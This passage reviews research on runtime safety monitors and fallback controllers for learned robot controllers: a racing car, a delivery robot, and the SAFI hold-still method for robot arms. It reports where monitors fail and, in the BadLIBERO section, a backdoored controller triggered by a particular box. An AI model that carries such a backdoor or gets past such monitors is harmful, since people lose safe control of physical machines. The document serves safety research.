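*On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues) tested four learned controllers on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Two had learned by imitating another controller's driving, one from camera images and one from laser distance measurements. The other two had learned by reinforcement learning. None was poisoned, and all four had trained in simulation on an empty track, so the danger came from moving them to a track with obstacles or to a real car.

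Twenty times a second, the monitor assumes that the current steering command will stay the same for one second and computes a series of boxes that contain every position the car could reach. If a box touches a wall or an obstacle, the monitor repeats the calculation in smaller steps, in case the boxes were too large. If a box still touches something, a fallback that steers towards open gaps takes over. The learned controller gets control back after it has proposed safe commands for 1.25 seconds.

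The real car had no collisions in 80 runs without obstacles, at speeds of 0.5 and 1 metre per second. However, the learned controllers did little of the driving. The table shows the average share of the time they were in control in the runs at 1 metre per second.

| Learned controller | Simulation, empty track | Simulation, six traffic cones | Real car, empty track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, camera | 79% | 54% | 10% |
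| Imitation, laser | 95% | 61% | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning, neural network | 11% | 13% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning, single weight matrix | 50% | 46% | 24% |

Most of the real track was less than a metre wide, compared with at least two metres in simulation, so a one-second forecast on the real track usually reached a wall. The neural network trained by reinforcement learning lost control often even in simulation, because it had learned to finish laps quickly and took corners aggressively. The 80 safe runs are therefore better evidence that the fallback can drive slowly around a small track than that the takeovers came at the right time.

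The simulated runs were less successful, with 93 collisions in 1,440. Of these, 53 happened at 1.5 metres per second with the two imitation controllers. Musau and colleagues had based the one-second forecast on the real car's stopping time, but the simulator modelled friction differently. They eliminated those 53 collisions in later simulations by forecasting further ahead.

Even with a longer forecast, the monitor checks only for collisions, so the car can still become unrecoverable before a takeover, as Musau and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not verify the fallback.

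On the car's own computer, the monitor's checks took about 10 milliseconds on average when each was allowed 25, and fewer than 0.1% missed their deadlines. When each check was allowed only 10 milliseconds, the average was about 5, and up to 1.7% missed their deadlines. The car did not use a real-time operating system, and in one of the 25-millisecond settings the slowest check in each run averaged 32 milliseconds. None of these figures includes the time the car took to respond to the fallback.

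### A delivery robot that needed more warning

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, a delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. In the first trials, an ordinary path-following controller drove the robot, and the team injected faults into it, such as reversing its steering for three seconds in simulation. The fallback was a slower or faster version of the same kind of controller, or a combination of the two.

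The monitor predicts where the robot will be if it keeps following its current command, and takes over if no fallback could recover from there. In a simulation that used the same equations as the monitor, predicting one 50-millisecond cycle ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path in 4,000 runs.

In a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and noisy sensors, however, the robot strayed up to 3.3 metres with a one-cycle prediction and needed a ten-cycle prediction to stay within the limit. The team then tried the supervisor on the real robot, which drove in circles of three sizes. The table adds up the results for all three circles and three choices of fallback.

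| Prediction | Takeovers | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

In the monitor's model, the robot turns at the commanded rate immediately and its wheels never slip. A real robot takes time to change direction, so the supervisor has to take over earlier. Fifteen cycles were enough in these trials, although 70 takeovers without a violation is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

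All three violations with a ten-cycle prediction occurred when the supervisor could use both fallbacks, and each followed a direct switch to the faster one. No violations occurred at that setting when only one fallback was available. Combining the two is safe according to the model, so this is another case where the model left too little margin.

Over 81,749 cycles, the supervisor took an average of 0.0281 milliseconds to decide, and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The worst case is about 147 times the average, and the team says this gap needs more investigation. Faster computing would have made almost no difference, though, because the slowest decision took only a twelfth of a cycle, while the robot needed more than half a second of warning to stay within its limit in every trial.

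In the last trial, a neural network drove the robot along an urban test track three times. The network had learned by imitating a person's driving and had not been poisoned or given an artificial fault. The supervisor took over an average of once per run, for about a second each time, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the route, which the team attributes to breaks in the planned path. The prediction covered 12 cycles, a setting the team had not tested in the earlier trials on the circles.

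### When stopping causes harm

A rover can usually end a takeover by standing still, but a robot arm may be holding something. Liu, Wang and colleagues studied this problem in simulation in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026). They retrained copies of a controller that could carry out a set of tasks with household objects, teaching the copies to avoid one prohibited task. They let the original controller begin that task and handed over to a retrained copy either early or later in the task. In most tests, the early takeover came ten control steps after the gripper began to close. The later one came halfway between that point and the end of the task.

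Some copies that did not start a task still finished it after taking over. One copy, trained to return the arm to its home position, never switched on a stove when it was in control from the beginning. When it took over early, it switched on the stove in 97.5% of trials, and when it took over later, it did so in every trial.

Leaving a task unfinished could also do damage. When the same copy took over from a robot that was putting a bottle on a rack, it never completed the task, but in 65% of the later takeovers the robot dropped what it was holding or made another object fall.

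Liu and colleagues' method, SAFI, trains the controller to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. The table compares three ways of retraining, with results averaged over three groups of tasks.

| Controller after the takeover | Task completed | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Original controller continues | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Copy trained away from the prohibited movements | 11.7% | 27.5% |
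| Copy trained to return the arm home | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| SAFI, trained to hold still | 1.3% | 0% |

Training a copy away from the prohibited movements prevented most completions but more than doubled the incidents, because the copy had not learned anything safe to do instead.

SAFI's response did not always last. For one group of tasks, Liu and colleagues extended observation after a later takeover from 220 steps to 440, and the share of trials in which the task was completed despite the takeover rose from 6.9% to 9.4%. All of these completions involved one bowl. The gripper was still touching it in 72.5% of trials after 220 steps but in only 32.5% after 440, so a fallback that eventually lets go is not enough for containment.

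A fixed command to hold still kept objects closer to their starting positions than SAFI did in every comparison. It would also suit a supervisor better because it does not come from the network being replaced. But Liu and colleagues tested SAFI only on tasks where this fixed command had already prevented both completion and incidents, so the low incident rates do not apply to cases such as a robot holding a pan over a flame. They note that a robot holding an unstable object may have to put it down instead.

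One of their settings, BadLIBERO, does include poisoned training demonstrations, which teach the controller to react to a particular box by picking it up and putting it in an area of the table chosen by the attacker. The takeover came either when the gripper first touched the box, or just before the robot would have released it or reached the target area.

When the backdoored controller stayed in control, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of trials, and 37.5% of trials had incidents. Six of the seven retrained copies stopped the attack completely, but three of those six still caused incidents, in 22.5% to 40% of trials. SAFI caused no incidents, although about one trial in eight did not meet the paper's definition of holding still.

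These results provide little evidence about when a supervisor should take over, because the researchers chose the moment themselves, without needing a monitor to detect the danger. They also trained SAFI on the poisoned demonstrations, which engineers could do only after finding them. The controller that took over was an edited copy of the backdoored one, so it would be a risky fallback against an undiscovered trigger.

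### Poisoned training, real hardware and takeover time

None of these tests combined all three.

| Test | Controller before takeover | Real machine? | Timing reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS rescue | human, unconscious | yes | altitudes during the dive |
| Pendulum | unpoisoned network | yes | separate computing steps |
| Rover | unpoisoned network, with altered commands in one test | yes | order to stop, within 100 ms |
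| Small racing car | four unpoisoned learned controllers | yes, and simulation | the monitor's check |
| Delivery robot | ordinary controller with injected faults, then an unpoisoned network | yes, and simulation | the supervisor's decision |
| BadLIBERO | network with a backdoor | no | no takeover delay |

Berrueta and colleagues' full-scale racing car also had an unpoisoned controller. Burbano, Huang, Rathbun and their colleagues did test backdoors on real hardware, using small robots, but they measured whether the attacks worked, not how quickly a supervisor could take over.

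A monitor that looks only at the plant's state and the proposed command responds the same way whether the command comes from a poisoned controller or a researcher injects it. Engineers can therefore learn a lot without a poisoned controller by sending the worst commands they can find, as Nesti and colleagues did when they drove the rover at the wall. Using a poisoned controller would also test whether the same corrupted records had affected the fallback or the monitor's model.

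The incomplete timing is more serious, because a containment proof must account for the longest possible takeover delay. These studies timed only parts of that delay, and the delivery robot trials suggest that the unmeasured parts can be much longer than the measured ones.
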